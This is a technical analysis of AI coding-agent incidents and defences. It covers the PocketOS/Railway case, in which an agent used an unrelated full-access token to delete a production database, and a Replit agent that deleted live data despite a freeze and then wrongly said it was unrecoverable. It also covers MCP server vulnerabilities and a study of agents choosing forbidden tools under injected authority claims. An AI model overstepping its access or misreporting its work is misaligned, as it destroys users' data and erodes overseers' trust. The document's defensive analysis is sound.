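The volume held PocketOS's live data, and deleting it also deleted the volume's backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane. The next morning, people arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

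Railway's version comes from Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. It confirms the parts that happened on Railway's systems:

| Part of the account | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was working in staging and met a credential mismatch | Yes | Says only that it was fixing "something unrelated" |
| The token was in an unrelated file | Yes | Confirms that it was on the user's machine |
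| PocketOS had created the token to manage domains | Yes | Doesn't mention its purpose |
| The token had full access | Yes | Confirms that it covered the whole account |
| One API call deleted the production volume at once | Yes | Confirms |
| The backups were gone too | Yes | Says they only looked unavailable |

Abdelwahab also writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database. Railway's records would show the request but not the conversation in Cursor, so the claim is probably based on Crane's account.

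Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and it wrote what the post calls a confession. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume's ID. This fits the facts but is weak evidence of the cause, because a model explaining an earlier action generates a plausible account from the text in its context, and that account may not match what produced the action. A log of what the agent had read before the call would be better evidence, but Crane's post doesn't include one.

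### How much data came back

Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. That matches Crane's post, written when Railway still had no answer after more than 30 hours. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a message that Tom's Hardware reproduced in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab then wrote that the customer was "back up with all their data".

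The data loss therefore seems to have been temporary. Railway says that all of the data was recovered, but Crane confirmed the recovery in a message without saying how complete it was.

Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used. The company keeps offsite "disaster backups" even for customers who didn't set up their own backups, and the ordinary backups may also have survived where customers couldn't see them. Customers couldn't restore either kind themselves, so PocketOS had to wait until the following Monday without knowing whether its data still existed.

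### A token for domains that could delete databases

Railway's *Public API* lists three types of token: an account token reaches everything the user has, a workspace token reaches one workspace, and a project token reaches a single environment in one project. Crane's post therefore overstates when it describes every Railway token as "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Project tokens were not new. In an older forum thread, *API key with restricted scope?*, pascal asked about narrower keys, and someone replied that project keys already worked with the API. PocketOS had an account token. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

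Crane is right about the lack of limits on operations, though, which matters more. Railway's three token types limit where a token works, but its list doesn't distinguish them by what they can do there. A live service's domains normally belong to its production environment, so a project token for managing them would also have covered that environment, and perhaps the volume in it. A credential that permitted only changes to domains would have stopped this deletion. Railway offers finer permissions through OAuth, but it designed that route for other companies' apps.

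PocketOS could also have kept the token off the machine where the agent worked. The token stayed usable until someone revoked it. In January, Railway began letting administrators require two-factor login for every member of a workspace (Railway, 2026), but this would not have helped because API tokens still worked without it.

### A volume ID without an environment

According to Abdelwahab, Railway's environments keep an action in staging from affecting production. But an account token gives access to both, and the agent's request specified a volume without specifying an environment. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume in one environment. The deletion call acts on the volume. If the agent found the volume's ID while looking at staging, its request could therefore have deleted more than the staging data. This would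 explain the accident, but neither Crane nor Railway has confirmed it.

The source code of a June 2026 version of Railway's command-line program shows that it handles deletion less strictly than milder operations. To attach or detach a volume, the program sends the volume's ID and the environment's ID. To delete one, it sends only the volume's ID. Before sending a deletion request, the program looks for the volume in the environment the user has selected, but this check runs on the user's computer, so a request sent directly to the API bypasses it.

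The handler could make the comparison itself:

```
volumeDelete(volumeId, environmentId):
    if the volume holds data outside environmentId: refuse
    otherwise: continue with the deletion
```

An agent that assumed it was working in staging would have sent the staging ID, and the handler would have refused the request. The check wouldn't catch an agent that looked up the volume and copied the production ID along with it. Separate accounts for staging and production protect a company better, with no production credentials on the machines that developers and their agents use. The company then has to maintain two accounts, but a request with a mistaken ID fails because the agent has no access to production.

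### Backups on the volume they protect

Railway's *Backups* contains the warning "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", which was still there in December 2026. Long before the accident, a customer, tlonny, had asked for a way around this in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. tlonny described often wiping test volumes and worried about one day wiping production by mistake and losing the backups too.

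Backups of this kind help when someone damages the data but leaves the volume in place. For a deleted volume, Railway's guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends dumps, which are copies of the database exported to a file that the customer can store anywhere. With daily dumps, PocketOS would have lost at most about a day of bookings, rather than the three months missing from the backup that Crane restored. The guide also advises customers to rehearse a restore and write down how long it took and how old the dump was.

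The guide's sample setup stores the dumps in a bucket within the same Railway project, although it mentions outside storage as an alternative. Outside storage is the better choice here because an account token can reach everything in the account. A copy is clearly out of the token's reach only if it is stored with another provider under a separate credential.

### The same deletion through two interfaces

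If someone at PocketOS had deleted the volume in Railway's dashboard, they could have restored it with one click. Railway had introduced a 48-hour grace period for deleted volumes eight months before the accident (*Changelog #0252*, 2025). Three weeks before the accident, Railway (2026) added the same delay for whole projects deleted from the command line. But a `volumeDelete` request to the API still took effect immediately. According to a reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, apparently from a Railway employee, dashboard deletions went through a path with a grace period, but the API call did not.

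Railway has since changed the API to match, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May. A safeguard belongs in the handler that performs the deletion, because every interface has to go through that handler. If the safeguard is only in the dashboard, it doesn't cover deletions made through other routes, which are the ones agents mostly use.

The mechanism is called soft deletion. The handler marks the object and takes it out of use, and a separate program erases the data later:

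```
delete(volume):   mark it "erase in 48 hours" and disconnect it
restore(volume):  remove the mark and reconnect it
every hour:       erase volumes whose 48 hours have passed
```

The delay has to cover everything the deletion would destroy, so Railway also had to postpone deleting the backups, which had disappeared from view along with PocketOS's volume. Other operations that destroy data need the delay too. In *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, May 2026), a user asked for help after replacing a database volume, and a reply explained that the 48-hour delay applied to deleted volumes but not to wiped ones. An agent's credential should also not let it end the delay early.

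Soft deletion limits data loss but doesn't prevent an outage, because the service stops until someone restores the volume. Someone also has to notice the deletion before it becomes permanent. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a company might not notice for weeks that an archive of old invoices is missing. A sent email can't be undone, but a handler can hold each message for a few minutes before sending it so that someone can still cancel it.

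### Preview and confirmation

A preview shows the effect of an action before it happens. Railway's staged changes feature collects edits to a project and shows the differences, and the edits take effect only when someone deploys them. A useful preview of a deletion would list the volume's name, its environment, the service that uses it and the backups that would be deleted with it. Seeing "production" in that list might have been enough for the agent to correct its guess.

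A preview gives a person control only if the agent can't approve the changes alone. Railway's remote MCP server has an `accept-deploy` tool that commits staged changes. Railway marks the tool as destructive and expects the host to prompt the user, so the protection works only if the host acts on that annotation.

A confirmation asks for a second, deliberate step. It works best when it applies to one exact object. The handler could answer a deletion request with a one-time code that is valid only for that volume, in that environment, for the next few minutes. Approval to delete a staging volume would then be useless for deleting a production one. But if the handler sends the code back to the agent, the agent can return it without anybody's involvement. The forms of confirmation differ in this respect:

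| Confirmation | Can the agent supply it? |
|---|---|
| An option such as `--yes` | Yes |
| The volume's name, typed out | Yes, once it has looked up the name |
| A one-time code in the API's reply | Yes |
| A link sent by email | Only if it can read the mailbox |
| A code from an app on a person's phone | Normally not |

Crane demands confirmations that an agent can't complete, but the post's first example is typing the volume's name, which an agent can easily do. This step could still prevent some mistakes, because the agent would have to look up the volume and might discover what it was about to delete. It would do little to stop an agent that had already decided to delete the volume.

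Railway's command-line program has both kinds of confirmation. The `--yes` option skips the question, but users who have turned on two-factor login also need a code. The June 2026 version validates that code first, then sends a deletion request containing only the volume's ID. The code protects the data on every route only if the deletion handler requires it. The program also refuses to let AI agents delete individual files from a volume, but Railway documents no such refusal for deleting the whole volume.

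Requiring a person to confirm every deletion would break useful automation. As Abdelwahab notes, deployment scripts rely on an API that carries out any authenticated request. A script that deletes test volumes each night can't wait for someone to confirm on their phone. A reasonable compromise is to use soft deletion everywhere and require a person's confirmation only in production.

### Written orders

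PocketOS had also given the agent written rules. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. It didn't literally cover a request to a cloud provider, although its purpose was clear enough. Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, describes guardrails that can stop shell commands that would destroy production systems. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running such commands. An approval prompt would have given someone a chance to stop the request, but it would have shown only `volumeDelete` and an ID, not that the volume belonged to production.

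Nine months earlier, in July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit had deleted a live database despite clearer orders. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an application. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told it in writing not to change anything without permission. These orders were text in the model's context and did not restrict its access to the database. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on the application would no longer have access to the live data.

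### Whether the agent or the infrastructure failed

Crane blames both Cursor and Railway. Railway has accepted part of the responsibility. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

The agent made a serious error. Its task didn't call for deleting anything, and it used a credential that nobody had given it for that task. A careful engineer would have asked about the mismatch. Abdelwahab writes that people who notice a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, but agents often continue and may make things worse.

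The opposing view appears in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*. In it, Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper, calls the accident "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy", and Aaron Rose of Check Point recommends giving every agent its own account with minimal permissions. Both companies sell security products. Rose's remedy would not have been enough here, because the agent found and used somebody else's token. An agent's own limited account protects a company only if the agent can't reach broader credentials.

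Railway had deliberately left delete tools out of an earlier MCP server, and its remote server launched with only seven tools, according to De Arkland on the company's blog. Abdelwahab claims that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that can be true only if the agent has no other way to reach the API. PocketOS's agent had a command line and a token. Railway's chief executive first said that the company had evals for this, meaning tests of how a model behaves, but tests of Railway's own agent could not have stopped a request from Cursor's agent.

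On balance, the infrastructure explains more of the damage than the agent's error, which started the accident. A tired engineer or a faulty script could have deleted the same data by sending the same request with the same token. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion whoever sent the request, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to undo. PocketOS was also partly responsible, because it left a powerful token in a file and had no recent backup outside Railway.

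The agent's conduct still matters because Railway's repairs apply only to Railway. An agent that searches a developer's files for credentials may find one for a payment service or a mailing list, where a single call can do harm that a grace period can't reverse.

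## Database servers that did not check the calls they received

Railway's API deleted a volume without checking which environment it belonged to. Akamai, which sells network security, built an automated tool that used AI to look for missing checks in about 300 official MCP servers. The researchers examined how each server authenticated callers, decided what they could do and passed commands to its back end, the database or cloud service that carries them out. They reported vulnerabilities in three servers, all of which connect agents to databases.

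Each vulnerability has a number in the public CVE catalogue and a severity score from 0 to 10:

| Server | Missing check | Severity | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Doris (CVE-2025-66335) | Validation of the database name | 5.3 | Yes, in version 0.6.1, March 2026 |
| Apache Pinot (CVE-2026-49257) | Authentication, which was off by default | 10.0 | Yes, in version 3.1.0, May 2026 |
| Alibaba RDS (CVE-2026-9680) | Authentication, on a server open to the network by default | 5.8 | Unclear for the component Akamai tested |

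Akamai calls the three servers representative of a broader problem. But its review doesn't show how common such faults are, because it doesn't report how many of the other servers passed or how often its tool missed a fault.

### One unchecked argument in Doris

Apache Doris is a database for analysing large amounts of data quickly. Through its MCP server, an agent can run queries in SQL, the language most databases use. The server already had a security layer, which Akamai describes in roughly these steps:

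1. The server verified the caller's token, a signed piece of data that identifies the user.
2. It created a security context, which recorded the caller's clearance (public, internal, confidential or secret) and the rules for validating queries.
3. The tool call reached an internal function, `exec_query`, with five arguments: the query, the database name, the catalogue name, the maximum number of rows and a time limit.
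4. The server validated the query, put the database name in front of it and sent the combined text to Doris.

None of these steps checked the database name, and the validator examined only the first part of the query. This left the server open to SQL injection, in which a program inserts outside text into a database command and the database treats some of that text as instructions. According to Akamai, anyone who gained access to a connected client could run any command on the Doris database. Because a model writes the arguments, an attacker could probably also have used prompt injection to supply a harmful database name.

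The database name could change what Doris executed even when the token, the clearance and the query were all valid. A host would have had trouble catching this, because a rule that allows the tool by name ignores its arguments, and someone reading an approval prompt would probably focus on the query.

For ordinary values, such as a customer number, the usual repair is to send the SQL with a placeholder and the value separately, so the database never interprets the value as SQL. Placeholders generally can't stand for the name of a database or table. The handler should instead look the name up in a list of databases that the caller may use:

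```
exec_query(caller, query, db_name, max_rows):
    database = the entry equal to db_name in caller's list of databases
    if there is no such entry: refuse
    if query is not exactly one read-only statement: refuse
    if max_rows is not a whole number within the limit: refuse
    run query in database, using an account that can only read
```

Akamai reported the fault on 27 November 2025, and Apache patched the code on 30 December. Apache Doris (2026) released version 0.6.1, which included the fix, on 13 March, and Chen (2026) announced the vulnerability on 17 April in *CVE-2025-66335*. People who installed only numbered releases therefore waited more than ten weeks for a fix that was already in the public source code.

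Version 0.6.1 added one shared module for validating SQL and more than 2,500 lines of security tests. A shared module makes sense because the same mistake had occurred elsewhere in the server. According to Apache, a second vulnerability let a database name reach a query for metadata (information about the tables), and the server ran that query without passing on the caller's authorization. *CVE-2025-66336* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the second vulnerability 8.1, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66335* (2026) rates the first 5.3. The lower score is hard to reconcile with Akamai's account, since running any command sounds worse than reading metadata.

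Version 0.6.1 fixed both vulnerabilities, but Apache's change log lists another fix in May 2026. The server had failed to recognise some read queries, which let them exceed the row limit.

### Optional authentication in Pinot

Apache Pinot is another analytics database, and the company StarTree maintains an MCP server for it. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-49257* (2026) reproduces the security advisory, which traces the vulnerability to default settings that left authentication off and made the server listen on every network interface of its machine. Any computer that could reach the server could call all 14 of its tools, including some that create or change table configurations.

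The server carried out these calls with its own Pinot credentials, usually those of a privileged account. This made it a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler, except that the caller didn't need an account. The severity score is 10.0 because an attack needed no login, no special conditions and no action by a user, and gave access to a separate system. How much an attacker could change depended on the server's account. If that account was read-only, Pinot would have rejected changes to its tables, but the attacker could still have read them.

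StarTree added optional authentication on 14 October 2025, two weeks after Akamai contacted the company. Akamai lists versions up to 1.1.0 as vulnerable. The advisory, which credits an independent researcher, confirms that authentication was also off by default in versions 2.1.0 to 3.0.1. Users who didn't turn it on remained exposed for another seven months.

Version 3.1.0 accepts connections only from the same machine by default and refuses wider network access unless authentication is on. It also analyses each query's structure and accepts only a single read-only statement, whereas earlier versions checked only whether the query began with `SELECT`, the SQL word for reading data. The default setup for desktop use opens no network port, according to Glama's *mcp pinot*, a copy of the project's instructions from September 2026.

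According to Grafana's *Command line flags*, the MCP server for Grafana, a monitoring product, logs a security error when it is run without authentication but still starts, because some users' existing setups depend on this. Grafana plans to make it a startup failure in a future major release.

### Conflicting records on Alibaba's server

Akamai found that one component of the MCP server for Alibaba RDS, a managed database service, accepted calls from the network without authentication. The component's only tool, `get_table_struct`, searches stored descriptions of tables. It changes nothing, but it can reveal the names and structure of a company's tables.

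Eight days after learning of the fault, Alibaba decided not to patch it, according to Akamai's timeline, which lists all versions as vulnerable. Alibaba later changed at least part of the server. In a December 2025 copy of the setup instructions, PyPI's *alibabacloud-rds-openapi-mcp-server*, the main server listened on all network interfaces. A June 2026 copy, Glama's *Alibaba Cloud RDS OpenAPI MCP Server*, has the server listen only on the local machine by default and requires a key for any other address.

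Alibaba itself registered the vulnerability in July 2026 as an insecure default in versions 1.8.0 to 3.1.2, according to GCVE (2026). The entry lists no fix or workaround, as OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-9680* (2026) notes. Neither the entry nor the setup instructions mention the table search that Akamai tested, so it may still accept anonymous calls. Administrators who use the table search should block outside access to its port.

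### Read-only checks and read-only accounts

Pinot's old check tried to decide from a query's text whether it was safe to run, and such checks fail repeatedly. In September 2026, AWS disclosed in *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) that some statements could get past the read-only check in Amazon's MCP server for MySQL. An earlier fault in Doris let users with read-only accounts make changes, and Apache fixed it in version 0.6.0.

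Like the shell commands that Claude Code's rules cover, SQL statements are hard to check because people can write the same operation in many ways. AWS fixed its check but calls the read-only mode a "best-effort safeguard" and says the effective limit is what the configured MySQL user has permission to do. If that user doesn't have permission to write, MySQL rejects the change however the statement is worded.

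Alibaba's server goes further for SQL queries. It creates a temporary read-only account, runs the query and deletes the account. However, the server has to hold a credential powerful enough to create accounts, and that credential might be misused through a fault in another of the server's tools.

### What the refund handler has to check

Because the host usually can't see the shop's records, the handler has to make its own checks even after the host has approved a call. Akamai's minimum is to authenticate connections, validate every parameter and give the server the narrowest possible access to the back end. The second Doris vulnerability adds another, the caller's right to the particular object. For the shop's `orders_refund`, the checks would be:

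| Check | What the handler verifies | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The call comes from the shop's agent, on behalf of a known customer | Anyone who can reach the server requests refunds |
| Right to the object | Order 4417 belongs to that customer | The customer gets a refund on somebody else's order |
| Type and range of every argument | `order_id` has the right format; `amount` is positive, in whole pence and no more than the unrefunded balance | The model confuses pence with pounds and refunds £4000 |
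| Credential | The payment key can only issue refunds | A fault in the handler gives access to the shop's balance |

The customer's identity has to come from the shop's login system. If the model supplied it as an argument, injected text could cause the model to name another customer, and the ownership check would pass.

The range check would still let the agent refund the whole £95 for a £40 lamp. To prevent this, the shop could replace `amount` with the ID of the item and let the handler look up the price:

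```
orders_refund(session, order_id, item_id):
    customer = the customer logged in to this session
    order    = order_id among customer's orders, otherwise refuse
    item     = item_id within order, otherwise refuse
    if the return period has ended: refuse
    in one database transaction:
        if item is already refunded or pending: refuse
        mark item as pending
    pay item's price with the refund-only key
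    mark item as refunded
```

The model no longer supplies the amount, so it can't get it wrong. The shop loses some flexibility, since the agent can't offer £10 off a scratched lamp. A separate tool for partial refunds could take an amount and reject anything above the item's price.

Without the transaction, two calls that arrive together could both read the lamp as unrefunded before either recorded a payment, and the customer would receive £80. If the payment service's reply is lost, the lamp should stay marked as pending until the handler confirms whether the payment went through.

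A server should refuse some calls regardless of who makes them. Apache Superset's *MCP Server Deployment & Authentication*, the documentation for a data dashboard product, describes tools that refuse to change dashboards managed by another system. The tools return a message saying that neither retrying nor changing permissions will help. The refund handler could refuse in the same way to refund a payment that the customer is already disputing with their bank. If the model gets a clear reason, it is less likely to waste calls trying to get the same refund another way.

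The receiving service can sometimes repeat the handler's checks. Since version 0.6.0, Doris's server has let administrators link each caller's token to its own database connection, so the database can apply the permissions of that connection's account even if the handler makes a mistake. The shop can't do this with refunds, because its payment service has no record of which customer is talking to the agent.

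### How common the faults are

Li and Gao collected 67,057 MCP servers from six registries and used their own tool to scan the servers from four of those registries. They found 833 servers with exploitable vulnerabilities. The rate among scanned servers is higher than 833 out of 67,057, because the scan didn't cover the whole collection. They also note that hosts forward the model's arguments without independently verifying them. A malicious server's description could therefore lead the model to pass harmful values to a faulty handler on an honest server.

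The security company Noma studied what tools can do, whether or not their code is faulty. The most common risk it found was the ability to change state or data, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*. The article says Noma used eight categories of risk and studied "hundreds" of popular MCP servers and Skills, which are sets of written instructions that an agent loads. It gives no exact sample size and no percentage for state-changing tools, so the finding shows at most that this risk ranked first. The refund tool would count as risky in such a study even if its handler made every check correctly.

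### The dispute over commands that start local servers

When an MCP server runs on the user's own computer, the host starts it with a command from a configuration file. Researchers at OX Security consider this a design flaw in MCP. They tested GPT Researcher, an AI research program that let users enter the command for starting a server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the program ran any command they entered, even when no MCP server started. The researchers traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code.

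OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* claims that the flaw exposes "up to 200K servers" to complete takeover. *Anthropic MCP STDIO RCE*, a page from another security vendor, PolicyLayer, says that OX actually identified a little over 7,000 publicly accessible servers. The evidence for individual products is stronger. OX's researchers ran commands on six live services with paying customers, and SecurityWeek reports that their work led developers to patch more than ten high or critical vulnerabilities.

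Anthropic doesn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability, because the user has to approve the change to the configuration file. This argument is mostly convincing on a personal computer, because the setting is meant to run a program and the person who approves it normally owns the machine. But approval doesn't help if an attacker can bypass it. Assured (2026) describes one attack route in which a prompt injection makes a coding assistant change the configuration without any click from the user.

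Anthropic's answer also doesn't work for an online service that lets visitors enter a command, because the visitor can approve the command but it runs on the service's computer. The command is an unchecked argument, much like the database name in Doris. The service can fix this by letting visitors choose from a fixed list of servers and storing the commands where visitors can't edit them.

OX wants the problem fixed in MCP's official code because tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to find it. Anthropic instead updated its security policy to advise caution with local servers and left the responsibility with developers. Anthropic had not changed its position by early May 2026, according to Assured, although several projects that use the code had patched their own products. OX later reported three more vulnerabilities in MCP servers and a related AI platform. Microsoft rejected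 one of these reports, saying the software was working as intended, according to OX Security's *MCP Security Alert*.

The official code can't distinguish a command sent by the computer's owner from one sent by a stranger, so it can't simply block the dangerous cases. It could require each application to list the commands it permits, though this would create more work for developers of desktop hosts. OX has the better argument about whether to require this by default. StarTree also made protection optional at first, leaving its server open to anyone on the network unless the administrator changed the settings.

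## A proxy that hides and blocks tools by role

A company with many tool servers may not want to depend on every handler to check its callers. It can put a proxy, or gateway, between its agents and the servers and keep one set of access rules there. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, built such a proxy and compared it with the simpler method of telling the model in its prompt which tools it may use.

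### Access by attributes

Attribute-based access control allows or denies a request based on properties of the caller, the requested resource and the situation. A rule might let agents in the payments team use payment tools during office hours. Because the rule identifies tools by tag rather than by name, it covers a new payment tool as soon as someone tags it as one.

In Uppala's proxy, each tool has one or more tags, such as `payments` or `analytics`. Each agent holds a signed token that states its role, and a policy file lists the tags that each role may use. Access doesn't depend on the circumstances of a call, so in practice the proxy controls access by role.

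Suppose the shop splits its support agent in two. The new support agent answers customers, and a payments agent issues refunds. The policy could look like this:

```yaml
roles:
  support:  [orders, messages]
  payments: [orders, payments]
tools:
  orders_lookup:  [orders]
  parcels_track:  [orders]
  customer_reply: [messages]
  orders_refund:  [payments]
  payouts_list:   [payments]
```

When an agent asks for the tool list, the proxy returns only the tools that share a tag with the agent's role:

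| Tool | Support agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| `orders_lookup` | Listed | Listed |
| `parcels_track` | Listed | Listed |
| `customer_reply` | Listed | Hidden |
| `orders_refund` | Hidden | Listed |
| `payouts_list` | Hidden | Listed |

The proxy applies the policy again when an agent calls a tool:

```
call(token, name, arguments):
    role = the role in token, if its signature is valid, otherwise refuse
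    tags = the tags of name in the registry, otherwise refuse
    if role may use none of these tags: refuse
    forward the call to the tool server
```

A customer might write to the support agent, claim to be the shop's finance director and ask it to run `orders_refund` on order 4417. If the model makes that call, the proxy blocks it because the token has the role `support` and the tool has the tag `payments`. The customer's claim has no effect because the proxy takes the role from the token, not from the conversation.

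Tags need to be chosen carefully, because Uppala's design gives a role access to any tool that shares at least one of its tags. A developer could reasonably tag `orders_refund` with both `orders` and `payments`, which would give the support agent access to it. A stricter rule that required the role to hold every tag on the tool would exclude the support agent but still allow the payments agent.

### The experiment

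Uppala assembled 507 tool definitions modelled on real services such as Stripe and GitHub, and wrote 200 tasks by hand. Each task gives the agent a role in one area and tempts it to use a tool from another. There are 50 tasks of each of four kinds:

- Direct tasks ask for the forbidden operation openly. An agent for customer records has to update a client's record and also charge the client's card.
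- Indirect tasks imply it. An analytics agent learns that an audit found users who shouldn't have access, and has to revoke it.
- Tasks with claimed authority cite a rank or an approval, such as a finance chief who wants an urgent refund.
- Multi-step tasks begin with something permitted. A developer agent has to merge a fix and then test it by charging an account.

The models ran under three conditions. In the first, they saw all the tools from both areas, between 71 and 182 per task, with no guidance. In the second, they saw the same tools, and the prompt listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all others. In the third, the proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list. The table shows how often each model selected a forbidden tool, and its four right-hand columns break down the results for the second condition.

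| Model | No guidance | Prompt | Proxy | Direct | Indirect | Claimed authority | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% | 34% | 58% | 34% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% | 6% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% | 12% | 12% | 22% | 0% |

The paper's abstract overstates how often models disobey instructions. It claims that they pick forbidden tools in 48–68% of scenarios "even when explicitly instructed not to", but those figures come from the condition without instructions. The 96% rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tasks with claimed authority comes from the same condition, and it fell to 22% when the prompt included the names of the permitted tools. The fair measure of disobedience is therefore 4–37%.

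A prompt cut Llama's rate of forbidden tool selections from 66% to 4%, which makes it useful against ordinary mistakes. But it is a poor access check, because an attacker who fails can try again with different wording.

Uppala also forced the models to call a tool in this test, so they couldn't decline or ask a question. A separate test let them choose whether to call one, and included 100 requests that the agent's permitted tools could not satisfy. When the prompt listed the names of the permitted tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool for 99% of these requests, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. The forced test therefore probably overstates the risk with Haiku, although the two sets of requests may differ in difficulty.

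All three models are small, and Uppala tried only one wording of the prompt. Stronger models might well obey more often. Three models are also too few to establish Uppala's conclusion that obedience has no reliable relationship to general capability.

### What the zero means

With the proxy, the models had to pick from a list that contained no forbidden tools, so any model would have scored 0%. As Uppala explains, this result follows from the design and doesn't depend on the failure rates in the other two conditions.

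The guarantee holds only if the policy and the tags are right, nobody else can sign tokens, and every call passes through the proxy. PocketOS's agent had a command line and a powerful token, so a proxy in front of its listed tools would not have stopped a request sent straight to Railway. The shop's tool server should therefore accept calls only from the proxy, and the agents should not be able to access the payment key.

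Uppala's guarantee also excludes chains of agents in which a later agent has broader permissions than the first, such as the one the shop has just built. If the support agent can pass requests to the payments agent, a customer who persuades the support agent to request a refund may get one through the payments agent, whose role permits the call. Guarding against this would require the support agent to include the customer's identity in its request and a later component to check that identity.

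The proxy adds little delay. Uppala reports less than 2 milliseconds per request, which is true of the median (1.5 ms), but one request in 20 took more than 2.5 ms and one in 100 more than 4.4 ms. These times are for listing tools on a single machine, and a busy network would add to them, but a model typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds to respond. The length of the prompt is a larger concern. Uppala estimates that naming the permitted tools in a registry of 500 would take about 25,000 tokens (units of text) in every request.

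Filtering had mixed effects on legitimate work. On 140 permitted requests, Llama's success rate rose from 73.6% with the full tool list to 82.1% with the filtered one, while Qwen's fell from 59.3% to 48.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded less than 20% of the time with either list, perhaps because it often asked for missing details before acting. The proxy itself never refused a permitted call.

### Why both checks are necessary

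A model can call a tool that isn't on its list. The tool's name may appear earlier in the conversation or in injected text, or the model may generate `orders_refund` by following the pattern of `orders_lookup`. Another program with the agent's token may call tools without requesting the list. If the proxy only filtered the list, it would forward all of these calls. Uppala reports no trial in which an agent called a hidden tool, so the shop should test this by sending a harmless call to a hidden tool with the support agent's token.

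The check at call time would stop forbidden calls on its own. Uppala's percentages count the tools that models selected, so they would stay high with a proxy that listed every tool but refused forbidden calls. Filtering the list mainly saves space in the model's context and avoids wasted attempts. Claude Code's bare-name deny rules also combine filtering with a check at call time.

When the tool a request needs is hidden, the model may still call another that can't do the job. In the test with impossible requests, filtering raised the share of cases in which Qwen called no tool from 35% to 86%. Llama's share rose only from 13% to 29%, so in the other 71% it called a permitted tool that could not satisfy the request. The shop's support agent might, in the same way, use `customer_reply` to promise a refund that nobody has issued. Telling it in its prompt that the payments agent handles refunds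 would help, though a prompt can't enforce this.

The proxy also needs an error message for calls to hidden tools. The Model Context Protocol specification has an "Unknown tool" error for names that don't exist. If the proxy returns the same error for a hidden tool, the caller learns nothing about what other agents can do. An explanation such as "refunds go through the payments agent" reveals more but is more useful to a model that called the tool by mistake. The shop's refund tool is hardly secret, so an explanation seems better here.

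### What a role can't settle

The policy lets the payments agent call `orders_refund` for any order and any amount.

In *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate rules about who may call which tool from checks on what a call contains. They propose running classifiers on each call, for example to detect personal data in the arguments, which might catch a reply to one customer that includes another's address. They acknowledge that when a classifier is wrong, the system records a tidy justification for a bad decision. Deciding whether a refund is due still requires a rule that checks the state of the account.

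### Requests that stand alone

Uppala's prototype has separate web addresses for listing and calling tools. MCP uses a single address for both, so an ordinary host probably couldn't use the prototype unchanged. However, the July 2026 revision of MCP makes gateways of this kind easier to build.

Before the revision, a host opened a session with a handshake, and the server could issue a session ID to include in later requests. According to the Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate, this tied the host to one copy of the server or forced all copies to share a session store. A gateway also had to inspect a request's body to find out what the request was for. Now every request carries its protocol version and the host's capabilities, and a request to a protected server also carries the access token, so any copy of the gateway can evaluate a request without having seen earlier ones.

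A server may still tailor its tool list to the caller's permissions, but the revision forbids it to vary the list by connection. A gateway can therefore filter tools by a role in the token, but not by a role assigned when the host connected and reused afterwards.

Requests can also include the name of the host application. The host supplies that name itself, so a gateway shouldn't base permissions on it.

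When a server responds to a call by requesting more input, the host sends the original call again with the answer attached. The gateway should apply its policy to the repeated call too, because the agent's rights may have changed while a person was answering.

### When the header and the body disagree

A gateway can authorize a call by checking the `Mcp-Name` header, which repeats the tool's name, but the tool server runs the tool named in the request body. If the header named `orders_lookup` and the body named `orders_refund`, the gateway would approve a lookup and the server would issue a refund.

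Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires every server that processes a request's body to compare it with the headers. If the values differ, or if a required header is missing, the server must reject the request with HTTP status 400 and a `HeaderMismatch` error. The same rule applies to arguments that a server has marked for copying into headers.

This protection depends on the server behind the gateway, and it doesn't extend to older versions of the protocol. According to *mcp spec compliance*, from the database company pgEdge, the company's server rejects mismatches in requests that use the new version but doesn't check these headers in requests that use older versions. The specification advises gateways that rely on the headers to reject requests with an older version number or none, but this also blocks hosts whose developers haven't updated them.

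The gateway could read the body instead. This takes more work per request, but the gateway then checks the same text that the server will act on. Reading the body is the better choice for a gateway that guards refunds, because the requests are short and a mistake costs money.

A gateway that does rely on the headers has to decode them correctly, because tool names with non-ASCII characters arrive encoded. If the gateway skipped the decoding under the shop's policy, it would refuse the call, because the encoded name would match no tool in the registry. Under a policy that blocked only certain names, it could let a call to a forbidden tool through.

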